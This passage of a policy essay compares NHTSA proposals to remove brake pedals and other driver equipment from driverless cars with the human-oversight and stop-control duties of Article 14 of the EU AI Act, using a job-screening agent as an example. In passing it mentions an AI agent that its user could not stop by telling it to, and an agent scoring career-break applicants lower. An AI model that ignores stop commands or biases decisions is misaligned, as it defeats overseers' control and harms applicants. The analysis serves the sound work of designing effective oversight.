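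Several other proposals would remove equipment intended for a driver. One in the Federal Register (2026) would drop the gear display from vehicles without manual controls. Drivers of the recalled Chryslers needed that display because the lever no longer showed the gear, but a passenger who cannot change gear has little use for it. Another proposal covers wipers and defrosters, which NHTSA notes are there to let a human driver see out.

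| Required equipment | Assumption behind it | Proposed or planned change |
|---|---|---|
| Foot brake | A person in the car decides when to stop | Remove for vehicles without driving controls (proposed June 2026) |
| Gear display | A person selects the gear | Remove for the same vehicles (proposed March 2026) |
| Wipers and defrosters | A person needs to see the road | Remove for the same vehicles (proposed March 2026) |
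| Mirrors and rear-view displays | A person checks behind the car | Update planned (announced July 2026) |
| Friction-type parking brake | It may have to serve as an emergency brake | Drop the friction requirement for all vehicles (proposed June 2026) |

The braking proposal would require a fault warning that passengers can see from every seat, but not a control that lets them stop the car. NHTSA has asked whether a phone notification would work better. Without such a control, either kind of warning would be of limited use.

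The bigger gap is in testing the system that replaces the driver. Stopping-distance tests show that the brakes work when software commands them, but not that the software will brake for a child in the road. NHTSA is developing performance requirements for automated driving and has announced a three-year, $5 million project to speed up the work. It had not proposed any requirements by the end of June, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA could therefore stop requiring a human control before it has a way to test the software's driving decisions. In the meantime, it would rely on its powers to investigate defects and oversee recalls.

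On the day it proposed the braking change, NHTSA also withdrew plans for AV STEP, a voluntary programme that would have offered companies possible exemptions in return for more reporting and public disclosure. Industry groups had objected to the burden, and NHTSA expected few companies to join. The National Safety Council wanted the programme to be compulsory.

The comment period on the braking proposal closed on 27 July 2026. Until a final rule takes effect, manufacturers still have to fit the brake pedal or obtain an exemption. Transport Topics reported that it was unclear whether regulators also planned to change rules affecting steering wheels.

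### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly describes what human overseers must be able to do, rather than the equipment they must have. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. A coding agent is not in this category just because it can do a lot of damage. Cars are covered mainly by separate EU vehicle rules.

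Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In any particular situation, they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

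Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button "or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A similar procedure could be a typed command or a switch that cuts off an agent's access to its tools. Halting in a safe state can be difficult, because an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases could leave some of them in neither.

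These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build the measures into the product or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 prescribes a procedure for one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two qualified people must generally verify a match separately before an organisation acts on it, with exceptions for some policing, migration and border uses. The second reviewer adds protection only if the two do not make the same mistakes, and both may accept a convincing false match for the same reason.

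Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company therefore can't rely on the 2024 text alone to know when it must comply.

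Standards may eventually narrow the choice of controls. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Companies will have a strong incentive to copy any stop procedure the standard describes, even though the law allows others.

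### An approve button at 300 actions an hour

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to screen job applicants, and a recruiter has to approve each action it takes, such as opening an application, scoring it or sending a rejection. If the agent takes 300 actions an hour, the recruiter has 12 seconds to review each one. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers took a median of 16.3 seconds even with the shortest prompt. At that speed, one recruiter could review about 220 actions an hour. With the more informative Cumulative Consent Ledger, the recruiter could review about 108. The company would have to slow the agent down, hire more reviewers or accept less careful reading.

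| Duty in Article 14 | What the approve button provides | What the recruiter still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system and detect anomalies | A view of one action at a time | Information about known weaknesses, and results across many applicants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Nothing, and repetition may make the bias worse | Training and feedback on mistakes they have missed |
| Interpret the output correctly | The score, perhaps with a reason | An explanation of what the score measures and how reliable it is |
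| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A chance to refuse the next action | A way to reopen rejected applications and decide without the agent |
| Intervene or stop safely | A pause whenever nobody clicks | A stop control that cancels queued work and keeps the records consistent |

The button is most useful for the last two duties. If every action really waits for approval, the recruiter can halt the agent by doing nothing, whereas Summer Yue could not stop hers by shouting at it. But refusing to approve one rejection email does not stop the agent from preparing the next, or recall the one it sent an hour ago.

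The button does much less to help the recruiter understand the system. Suppose the agent gives slightly lower scores to people who have taken career breaks. Each rejection may look reasonable, and the recruiter could approve all of them without noticing the pattern. Reading each application more carefully might not help, because the pattern appears only when hundreds of applicants are compared. The company also can't assume that the recruiter would catch more obvious errors, because Anthropic's paid testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven.

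A different design would let the agent read and score applications without asking but hold all rejections until the end of the day. The recruiter would then review borderline cases and a random sample, and compare rejection rates between groups of applicants. They could reopen any application and use a stop control to cancel every unsent email. This would probably meet Article 14 better than the approve button, even though the recruiter would approve far fewer actions. However, a biased score could still harm someone whose application fell outside the sample.

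The Act's flexible wording permits this design, but it also lets a company argue that an approve button and a training video are "appropriate and proportionate".

### Whether the law should name the control

A fixed control keeps the manufacturer from deciding when people should be able to intervene. Drivers know how to stop an unfamiliar car, whatever its maker thinks of their skill. Boeing, by contrast, did not tell pilots that it had changed what the 737 MAX's control column could interrupt. A fixed rule is also easier to enforce. An inspector can find a brake pedal in seconds, while a dispute over whether oversight is "effective" may need experts on both sides.

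The opposing argument is that a company can keep the required override in its interface after it has stopped giving anyone real control. Tesla's check for hands on the wheel had this weakness at Key Largo. In the hiring example, the company could show an auditor a log with the recruiter's name beside all 300 actions in an hour. The log would look like evidence of close supervision, but so many approvals in an hour are a reason to doubt it. The company could also use the log to blame the recruiter for a discriminatory rejection, the kind of misplaced responsibility that Data & Society warns about.

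A fixed control makes sense where people need to act by reflex and the right response is well known, as when braking a car. It makes much less sense for supervising an agent, because designers are still learning which controls people can use well. A law could still reasonably require a stop control that works without the agent's cooperation, since this requirement does not depend on how the rest of the interface looks.

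Unlike Article 14, the American braking standard also requires a measurable result, which is that the car must stop within a set distance. NHTSA's proposal would keep that requirement for driverless vehicles while dropping the requirement for a foot control. A comparable test for an AI system could set a pass mark for catching the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose, and a time limit for reaching a safe state after someone presses stop. Testers would have to run it at the speed at which the company uses the system, because a recruiter might catch most planted errors at 20 actions an hour and very few at 300.
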